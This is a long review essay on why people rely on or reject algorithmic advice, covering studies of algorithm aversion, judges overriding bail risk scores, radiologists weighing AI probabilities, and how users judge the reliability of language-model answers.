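Suppose someone's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A person who is equally likely to be off by 0 or 9 causes an average displeasure of (0 + 3)/2, or 1.5. Someone with these preferences would choose the person, even though the person's average error is larger, at 4.5.

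The preference also holds for functions other than the square root. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) uses the more general penalty e^α, where e is the size of the error. An α of 1 counts every unit of error equally, and an α of 0.5 gives the square root. In this example, the person is preferred to the algorithm for any α below about 0.85, so even a mild tendency to discount large errors is enough to produce the preference.

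The third step needs more care, because people also find unpredictable outcomes hard to forecast. Suppose that in a predictable setting the algorithm is always off by 1 and the person is off by 0 or 9. The algorithm has the lower average penalty, 1 against 1.5. If lower predictability adds 3 to the algorithm's errors alone, the person becomes the better choice, as before. But if it adds 3 to everyone's errors, the person is off by 3 or 12, and the algorithm still has the lower average penalty, 2 against about 2.6. The argument therefore works only if people think that unpredictability reduces the algorithm's chance of a near-perfect answer more than it reduces their own.

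Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 people. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, some of the studies gave people forecasting tasks with different levels of uncertainty and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, more participants chose their own forecasts over the algorithm's, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. The results suggest that this mattered less to many of them than their belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

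In other studies, participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to make a large error. They would pay more for such a model even when expected earnings were equal. Distrust of machines can't explain this preference, because both options were models.

These studies are the most direct evidence that irreducible uncertainty alters reliance, since the researchers varied the uncertainty while keeping the algorithm as good as it could be. They also imply that progress in forecasting won't remove the problem, because a better algorithm can remove only avoidable errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports that Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that waiting for better algorithms won't persuade people to use them in uncertain domains.

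The 2015 experiments fit the argument less well. In Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiments, every group asked about perfect forecasts thought the model was more likely than a human to make one. Among people in the larger experiment who believed this, 63% of those who had not seen the model err chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The belief that humans are more likely to forecast perfectly therefore can't fully explain why people abandon algorithms after seeing them err.

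Dietvorst has also suggested that people use human judgment by default and judge an algorithm by whether it meets some performance target rather than whether it beats the human. In a study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that the algorithm usually missed their target kept to human forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better than they would. As uncertainty rises, this would produce the same shift, because the algorithm misses the target more often and people don't hold the human to it. This could happen even if people didn't believe they could forecast the unpredictable.

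### When wanting a near-perfect answer is reasonable

Dietvorst's 2025 article suggests that many people aim for a small chance of perfection rather than for small errors, so accepting a higher average error may not be a mistake for them. In one of its 16 studies, participants saw how many of the five petals had spots on each of 35 flowers, then predicted the number for the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median was 4, and the most common number was 5. Predicting 3.2 would minimise the average squared error, and predicting 4 would minimise the average absolute error. But 68% of participants predicted a number within half a petal of 5, the answer most likely to be exactly right.

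Confusion doesn't seem to explain this preference. In a similar study about product ratings, 68% of the people who got three numeracy questions right made predictions close to the most common rating, compared with 54% of those who got only one right. Dietvorst lists several possible reasons for the preference, including that people may remember forecasts simply as right or wrong, or may be used to contests that reward only the winner.

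Whether the preference is a mistake depends on how much worse the consequences get as the error grows. Someone who guesses a friend's shoe size gains nothing from being two sizes out instead of four, so it makes sense to pick the most likely size. A shop manager who pays to store every unsold coat loses more money with each additional one, and would do better with the method that has the lower average error.

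People can also have a legitimate goal but a mistaken belief about how to achieve it. In the first admissions experiment, participants earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth and nothing for the others, so they should have wanted near-perfect answers. The bonuses imply that the model came that close about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. Most people who wanted near-perfect answers should therefore have chosen the model.

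For probability forecasts, the same preference could favour overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and let the error be the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A forecast of 70% is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, while a forecast of 100% is exactly right on seven days in ten. If the penalty is the square root of the error, the 70% forecast has an average penalty of 0.63 and the 100% forecast 0.30. The Brier score, which squares the error, favours the 70% forecast, at 0.21 against 0.30. This suggests that people may prefer a neighbour who says it will rain to a weather service that says 70%, though this is an extrapolation, because Dietvorst's 2025 studies concerned predictions of single numbers.

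### The perfect automation schema

Automation researchers have an older explanation for why people judge a machine's errors harshly, the "perfect automation schema", which Madhavan and Wiegmann set out in 2007. As Prahl (2018) describes it in the doctoral dissertation *Mortal Versus Machine*, people expect machines to be rigid, consistent and reliable, and humans to be adaptable but fallible. They therefore rely heavily on a machine at first, and an error violates their expectations more than the same error by a person would.

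The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed almost the reverse in 1986. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, his idea was that people believe algorithms will necessarily err but humans are capable of perfection. Dietvorst and Bharti's argument depends on people holding a similar belief.

The perfect automation schema and diminishing sensitivity to error both predict that people will reject imperfect algorithms, but their predictions differ in the situations below. These predictions assume that nothing else affects the decision.

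| Situation | Perfect automation schema | Diminishing sensitivity to error |
|---|---|---|
| People know the outcome is unpredictable but have not seen the algorithm err | They rely on it heavily | They already tend to avoid it |
| A person and an algorithm make the same errors | They punish the algorithm more | They treat both alike |
| Two algorithms have the same average error, but one is more variable | They have no reason to prefer the variable one | They prefer the variable one |
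| Someone explains why the algorithm must sometimes err | They become more tolerant of its errors | They still want a better chance of perfection |

The preference for variable models supports diminishing sensitivity. Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments with camouflaged soldiers support the schema, because people kept more trust in an aid when they were told why it might err. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) also supports the schema. In its experiment, people received forecasting advice from a human or an automated adviser. They did not use human advice more overall, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one.

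Prahl later had participants make 20 forecasts and gave them a new adviser halfway through. After bad advice, participants used an automated adviser less if it had replaced a human, perhaps because the contrast strengthened their expectation that a machine would do better.

One result from the airline experiments counts against the schema. In the smaller experiment, people who had seen both forecasters rated the model's performance, relative to their expectations, at an average of 3.11 on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". On average they were not disappointed, yet they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. They may have misremembered their expectations.

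Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion. This explanation doesn't depend on people expecting perfection. Participants in the 2015 experiments also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. People who reason this way would expect an algorithm to repeat its errors, while thinking a person might stop making theirs. But this reasoning fails for errors that come from irreducible uncertainty, which neither a person nor an algorithm can learn to avoid.

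### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found that people rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimates. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from earlier participants.

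Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm on less certain matters, such as forecasting songs' positions in the following week's charts and predicting how attractive one person would find another. Prahl had suggested that people prefer automation for diagnosis, where a signal is either present or not, and humans for forecasting. If that were generally true, aversion would be a particular problem for probabilistic aids, but the song forecasts are evidence against it.

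Participants in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and seeing mistakes produced the aversion found in 2015. Later studies let participants see mistakes. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants forecast a river's level over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and the rest was good. After the bad advice, the 87 participants in the final sample did not turn away from the algorithm more than from a human expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice then grew more over time than their use of the expert's. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest drop.

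More recent replications also failed to find algorithm aversion. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (Schultze and Darrah, 2025) reports that studies of weight on advice have found little aversion, and that methodological problems weaken the few exceptions. Schultze and Darrah's own preregistered study created what they considered ideal conditions for aversion and found appreciation instead. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) failed to replicate aversion in two preregistered studies in which feedback showed participants that the algorithm was good but not perfect.

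People respond to poor advice outside the laboratory. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days, and found that they tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. This is sensible, so it isn't in itself algorithm aversion.

A large meta-analysis found a slight average aversion to AI. Its published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, covers 440 effects from 172 studies up to 2023, with 76,142 participants. On average, responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to humans. The gap was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. It was 0.27 when the human was an expert and about zero otherwise, which may partly explain why Logg and colleagues found no aversion when they compared an algorithm with ordinary people.

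Few of these effects concern algorithm aversion as defined here, because the AI outperformed the human in only 35 of the 440. For those 35, the average gap was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. For another 275, the analysis recorded no comparison of performance. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence of who performs better. Most of the meta-analysis seems to measure that form, and the preference may be reasonable if people have grounds to think the human is better.

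### Choosing a forecaster or weighing its advice

The studies that found aversion after errors mostly asked people to choose a forecaster, while those that found appreciation mostly measured how much weight people gave to advice. A choice can exaggerate a small change in opinion. Suppose someone would give the algorithm 55% of the weight and their own forecast 45%, then reverses these weights after seeing the algorithm make an error. The weight on the algorithm falls by only ten percentage points, but their choice switches from the algorithm to their own forecast.

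Whether a study measures choices or the use of advice can't fully explain the conflicting findings. Studies of choices don't always find aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than they chose the human. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided in simple choices between a human and an algorithm, and three choice experiments by Schaap and others, with 841 participants, found limited evidence of aversion as a default. Studies of advice use can also find aversion. Prahl and Van Swol found that after bad advice, people reduced their use of advice more when it came from automation than when it came from a human.

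People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Studies of weight on advice usually compare two outside advisers, while most of Dietvorst's experiments had participants choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, people also bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's judgment. Even then, seeing the model err made them less likely to choose it, so attachment to their own judgment only partly explains why people reject algorithms.

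People can also underuse algorithms even when they prefer them to human advisers. In the weight experiment, the advice was the average of 415 people's estimates and was one pound from the true weight. A participant who understood where it came from should have adopted it almost entirely, but those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway toward it. People similarly underused good aids in the dot and face-matching tasks.

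Some researchers count this kind of underuse as aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, defines algorithm aversion as rejecting correct algorithmic advice and found a rate of about 45% in both groups. By that measure, someone who rejects advice because of good evidence against it counts as averse if the advice turns out to be correct. The measure also can't show whether that person would have accepted the same advice from a human.

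The evidence on irreducible uncertainty comes from choices between a person's own forecasts and an algorithm's, which resemble a manager's decision to adopt a forecasting system or keep forecasting by hand. Uncertainty may well discourage people from adopting a good system. But people face a different decision when they already have a forecast on the screen and only have to decide how far to move towards it. The studies of weight on advice give little reason to expect aversion there, but they compared labels for the adviser and didn't vary how predictable the outcome was.

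## What changes when the user may adjust or ignore the advice

A route planner is advisory but need not be probabilistic, since it can find the shortest route by fixed rules and the driver may still take another. A rule that automatically buys shares whenever it calculates a 55% chance of a rise is probabilistic but not advisory, because nobody decides on each trade. Using probabilities affects what counts as an error and how users learn from outcomes, while leaving the decision to users affects what they can do with an output they doubt.

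Much of the older research already concerned advice. The students in Skitka's flight simulation could ignore any directive, but operators of the pasteurisation plant could only leave a controller on automatic or take over. Someone who doubts a forecast can move part of the way towards it, consult it only in hard cases, or follow it one day and override it the next.

### Moving part of the way

Researchers measure partial adjustment as the weight on advice:

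weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, a statistical model forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 110. The weight on advice is (110 − 100)/(140 − 100), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted its forecast.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the manager and the model are. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

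best weight = m² / (m² + a²)

where m is the manager's typical error and a is the model's. If the manager is typically off by 20 coats and the model by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, which reduces the typical error to about 9. With a weight of 0.25, the typical error is about 15. The manager gains from the advice but would do better to copy it. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both forecasts rely on last year's sales, the best weight is exactly 1.

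A yes-or-no decision may not show that a user partly adjusted to the advice. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk exceeds 50%. The doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and raises the estimate to 40%. The weight on advice is 0.5, but the doctor still doesn't treat the patient. Anyone who recorded only the decision would conclude that the doctor had ignored the score.

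Professionals rarely write down an estimate before they see the advice, so researchers can seldom calculate this weight in field studies. Instead, they count overrides, show the advice in a random selection of cases, or compare cases just above and below a cutoff.

### Forecasters who could see a model's forecast

In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) tested partial adjustment on events whose outcomes were not yet known. Their system, SAGE, combined human and machine forecasts in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over eight months of 2019, 1,085 people recruited online forecast the answers to 398 questions, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi that November. They gave a probability for each possible answer and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

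The organisers had 538 of these people work on a separate control platform without charts or models. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned the other 547 to three versions of SAGE. The first showed historical data, the second added a statistical model's forecast, and the third also let users change the model or adjust its forecast. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions.

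SAGE's best method of combining forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Machine forecasts may have contributed little to this improvement. The SAGE method used forecasts from people on both platforms, so it drew on about twice as many forecasters as the control did. When Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the result, a better way of averaging the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's human forecasters, some of whom had seen the model, brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts themselves supplied the rest.

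The comparison between versions of SAGE is more informative about advice. Combined forecasts from people who could see the model's forecast were 6% more accurate than those from people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average individual accuracy hardly differed. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the model helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, because the best quarter of scores was better among people who saw its forecast. But scores among those people were also more spread out, and a wider spread improves the best quarter even if the spread is unrelated to skill.

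Ordinary forecasters probably underused the model. On the 153 questions that allowed a comparison, its forecasts were more accurate than the average human forecast, so many people could have improved their accuracy by copying them. This inference rests on accuracy rather than on a measurement of how far people moved toward the model's forecasts. The model only extrapolated past data and was far weaker than the AI forecasters that now perform at expert level, so people had less to gain from copying it than they would from copying a model today.

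People could add something to the statistical forecasts, since the best model and the best combination of human forecasts tended to succeed on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. But Benjamin and colleagues found no characteristic of a question that clearly indicated which would do better, so users had little basis for deciding when to deviate from the model. Users of the most elaborate version rarely used the tools for adjusting the model. Half an hour of training in probability and how to weigh a model's forecast seems to have helped more than the tools did. Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones by about half a standard deviation.

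### Judges who override risk scores

A judge may know something relevant that a risk score leaves out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, gives the example of a gang tattoo. Judges also respond to noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue. And they may have aims other than preventing crime, in which case an override does not mean they disagree with the prediction.

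Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

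Many of the judges' deviations favoured young defendants, who have high risk scores but whom courts have traditionally considered less culpable. These deviations reflected views about culpability rather than private information about risk. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation. Other deviations are harder to defend, because in the courts where the scores had the most influence, black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

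Bail decisions allow a better test of private information because the law may limit judges to one aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases in a large city on the US East Coast. Judges there could legally consider only whether defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention, or 18% overall.

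Angelova and colleagues separated a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those released with the misconduct expected among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would match it on this comparison. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants from the records of more lenient judges who received similar cases.

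On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Both groups used the information in the risk score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an address in another state, and detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the more successful judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Private information therefore seems to have justified the overrides of a small minority, while most judges underused the algorithm.

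A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a different result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field trial of its kind in criminal justice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In about half, chosen at random, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

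The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Harsh recommendations had more effect than lenient ones. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement from 43% to 52% when the algorithm recommended cash bail, and from 85% to 89% when it recommended release without a deposit.

The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could establish this without knowing how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, so the groups with and without one should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 600 in one group and 620 in the other are released without cash bail and behave well.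 The judge must then have required cash bail unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people in the second group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 judges because the two studies made different comparisons. In that study, the algorithm released the same share of defendants as each judge, which tests only how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the algorithm's own cutoff. In the Dane County hearings where the judge had not seen its advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge required it in 25%. The algorithm might have done better with a more lenient cutoff. Because it would have made more errors than the judge as it was, the judge's frequent overrides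 were not a sign of underuse, though they may have corrected a badly chosen cutoff without drawing on any private information.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such studies that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them and show no sign of relying on them too much. They add that this should ease fears of automation bias in court. The evidence supports their claim about average effects, but a high override rate doesn't rule out automation bias. A judge who rejects many sound recommendations may also accept an unsound one despite contrary evidence in the file. To detect this, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and what evidence the judge had at the time.

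### Radiologists who see an AI's probability

Radiologists, like judges, have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information about the patient's case, or both. The additional information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to how the radiologists combined the evidence. A more accurate AI than the one in this study, which first circulated in 2023, might have helped more, but it would not correct that problem.

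The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both drew partly on the same image. These two mistakes can cancel out or add up, depending on whether the radiologist and the AI agree.

Suppose half of all patients have a certain disease, and an AI that has taken into account everything the radiologist can see estimates one patient's risk at 90%. The correct estimate is then 90%, whatever the radiologist thinks. A radiologist who independently arrives at 70% and treats the two estimates as separate evidence will conclude that the risk is 95%. If the radiologist also underweights the AI's estimate, treating it as 75%, the result is 88%, which is nearly right. But a radiologist who starts at 30% will reach 79% by making only the first mistake and 56% by making both. The error from making both mistakes is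 therefore larger when the radiologist and the AI disagree, which is when advice matters most.

By this account, radiologists underused the AI, and their private information justified only some of their departures from its advice. The cause also differs from that in the fact-checking experiment, where overconfidence led to underuse. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might correct the underweighting, but they still wouldn't know how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

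### Responsibility and blame

A person who may ignore an aid formally makes the decision, but in practice may contribute little to it. Douer and Meyer developed a measure of this contribution and tested it in the factory task with red and green lights. It uses entropy (H), which expresses uncertainty in bits:

responsibility = H(action, given the aid's output) / H(action)

The measure of responsibility is the share of uncertainty about a person's action that remains once someone knows what the aid advised. Responsibility is 100% if the advice reveals nothing about the action, and zero if the person always follows the advice. Suppose an aid flags half of all items as defective. A person who follows it in 90% of cases, whichever answer it gives, has a responsibility of 47%. If the person follows it in 99% of cases, responsibility falls to 8%.

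Douer and Meyer compared students' responsibility with the level that would give the best results. Students who could barely tell the items apart should have relied mostly on the more accurate light, with a responsibility of 12%. Their responsibility averaged 46%, and they performed worse than the light alone. In the other three combinations of student and light, responsibility was closer to the ideal. Students judged their own contribution fairly well, and rated their responsibility lower when the light was more accurate.

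The user's ideal responsibility also depends on whether the designers and the user agree about which mistakes are worse. Douer and Meyer calculated that if the accurate light had a much lower threshold and also flagged 65% of the intact items, the same students' ideal responsibility would rise from 12% to 73%. Similarly, a judge has good reason to override an accurate algorithm more often if they consider unnecessary cash bail a more serious error than the designers did.

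The measure captures how closely actions match advice, not how much the advice influenced them. In the Dane County figures, it puts the judge's responsibility at 83% in cases with a visible recommendation. It is still only 91% in cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, because the judge and the algorithm responded to some of the same facts. The difference of about eight points better represents the recommendation's influence, and finding it requires a comparison with unaided decisions, which the trial provided.

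Blame, unlike causal contribution, depends on what other people think of the decision. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score can protect a judge from some of the blame for a release. This might explain why average sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter after the state introduced risk scores, even though the scores could only authorise longer sentences for them. Stevenson and Doleac offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly.

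Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, came closer to a test. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but did not change how risk was calculated. Judges also now had to consider the risk ratings, which Albright estimates they had already done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the effect of this obligation, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

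The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, since some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on whoever designed the recommendation. Judges may also have taken it as a statement of how lenient the state wanted them to be, which would have the same effect even if they weren't worried about blame. A probability alone leaves the user to decide how much risk is too much, and to answer for that decision. Under either explanation, adding a recommendation to a probabilistic aid can change decisions even when the probability stays the same.

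Blame can also discourage overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) treat a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. Judges in the East Coast city nevertheless overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so this penalty can't have been prohibitive. The students in Skitka's flight simulation had no careers at stake, but those who felt that the aid took over responsibility also followed more of its wrong directives. A sense of shared responsibility may therefore increase reliance even when nobody will be blamed.

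### Advice compared with unattended automation

In the older monitoring experiments, people became complacent when they were busy and nothing prompted them to check the machine. A judge who receives a risk score must still make a decision before anything happens to the defendant. Each case therefore requires at least a moment's attention, which gives this kind of complacency less opportunity to develop.

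Being free to adjust or ignore advice no longer protects against an aid's errors if the aid determines which cases people see. Suppose a hospital's software sorts scans by risk and radiologists examine only those it flags. A radiologist reviews every flagged scan, but nobody looks at a scan that the software wrongly leaves out. The protection would also disappear if a court adopted recommendations automatically unless a judge objected within a day. Both systems could be called advisory, but their output would take effect whenever nobody intervened.

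Laboratory findings on automation bias are a closer match because they concern advice, but on average they are a poor guide to how far the judges and radiologists relied on it. Skitka's students relied too heavily on their aid, following about 65% of its wrong directives. In contrast, most of the judges in the East Coast city and the radiologists underused their aids, while judges in Virginia departed from the scores to pursue other aims.

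However, the rates are not comparable, because the 65% is a share of directives known to be wrong, while the judges' override rates cover all recommendations. A judge who overrides 18% of recommendations could still be following most of the wrong ones.

The evidence also does not show that time to deliberate determines whether people follow advice. Bail hearings in the East Coast city generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand from a short report, yet they overrode one recommendation in six. Students in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues had ample time to check each recommendation, yet they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. Expertise is not necessary for independence either. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, algorithmic advice led lay participants to change their predictions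 of reoffending in only 7% of cases, although many of their initial predictions may already have agreed with the advice.

Unlike Skitka's students, the judges, the radiologists and those lay participants all had evidence about each case in front of them. Time pressure may therefore matter mainly when it stops people from looking at the evidence. Researchers could test this by giving judges files from old cases with known outcomes and adding some deliberately wrong recommendations. They could randomly vary the time allowed and whether the relevant facts are on the first page or deep in the file.

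## Language models as decision aids

Courts use a pretrial risk score to answer one question about each defendant, but people can ask a language model for advice on almost anything, from punctuation to a career change. The model's answer may differ if the user asks again, and its developers may replace it within months. It often gives no probability, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. These properties make it hard to measure the aid's reliability, which earlier experimenters on trust in automation controlled more closely than any other variable.

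### Why one reliability figure is not enough

The experimenters decided how often the aid would err in the flight simulation and the coloured-dot tasks, but a language model's error rate depends on what people ask it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of grammar questions and 60% of travel questions. It will be right 88% of the time for someone who asks four grammar questions for every travel question, and 67% of the time for someone who does the reverse, but neither person can tell from their overall figure how far to trust the next answer.

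Reliability can vary almost as much within one subject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on dermatology. GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7% of multiple-choice questions from existing test sets, but 77.1% of open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training. Gemma 3, the weakest of the five, scored 76.9% and 37.5%. Its open-ended score rose to 60.2% when it could search a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The two sets of questions differed in format as well as novelty, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But anyone who knew only the multiple-choice scores would have overestimated how well the models would do on the new cases. A score for one version of a model may be an equally poor guide to how the next version will perform.

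Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, a reliability of 70% can describe two different kinds of model. One might answer each yes-or-no question correctly on 70% of attempts, while another is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. If the attempts are independent, asking the first model three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 78%, but doing the same with the second leaves its accuracy at 70%. Users can tell that an answer is doubtful if it changes when they repeat the question, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

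A model's average confidence can match its accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects measurements of how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For realistic factual questions, most results fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right answers.

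### Reading confidence from wording

Most users never see a model's internal confidence and have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

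With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence in the same answers. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for participants and about 1 for the models. Students in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, who could check each recommendation against a map, had a d′ of nearly 2.

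Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They may not do so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only about half of them right. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

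In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording. Participants gave lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure". They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate.

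Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The reported figures imply that about 52% of the model answers they accepted were right. Participants therefore had some sense of which answers to doubt, but did not replace them with more accurate ones.

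*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible than older automated advice. The effect of longer explanations supports this, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. Automation bias can be large even without fluency. In an experiment by Dratsch and others, described in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category suggested by a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

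### Beliefs that spread from one task to another

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people who use one assistant for many purposes judge it separately for each. The study used a scripted assistant because a real model's accuracy fluctuates with the context. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

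Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate in one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was three to four points higher. General optimism could explain part of this, since some people may rate everything highly. But the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, except when the analysis included participants' beliefs. Optimism can't explain that link, because the order of the tasks was random.

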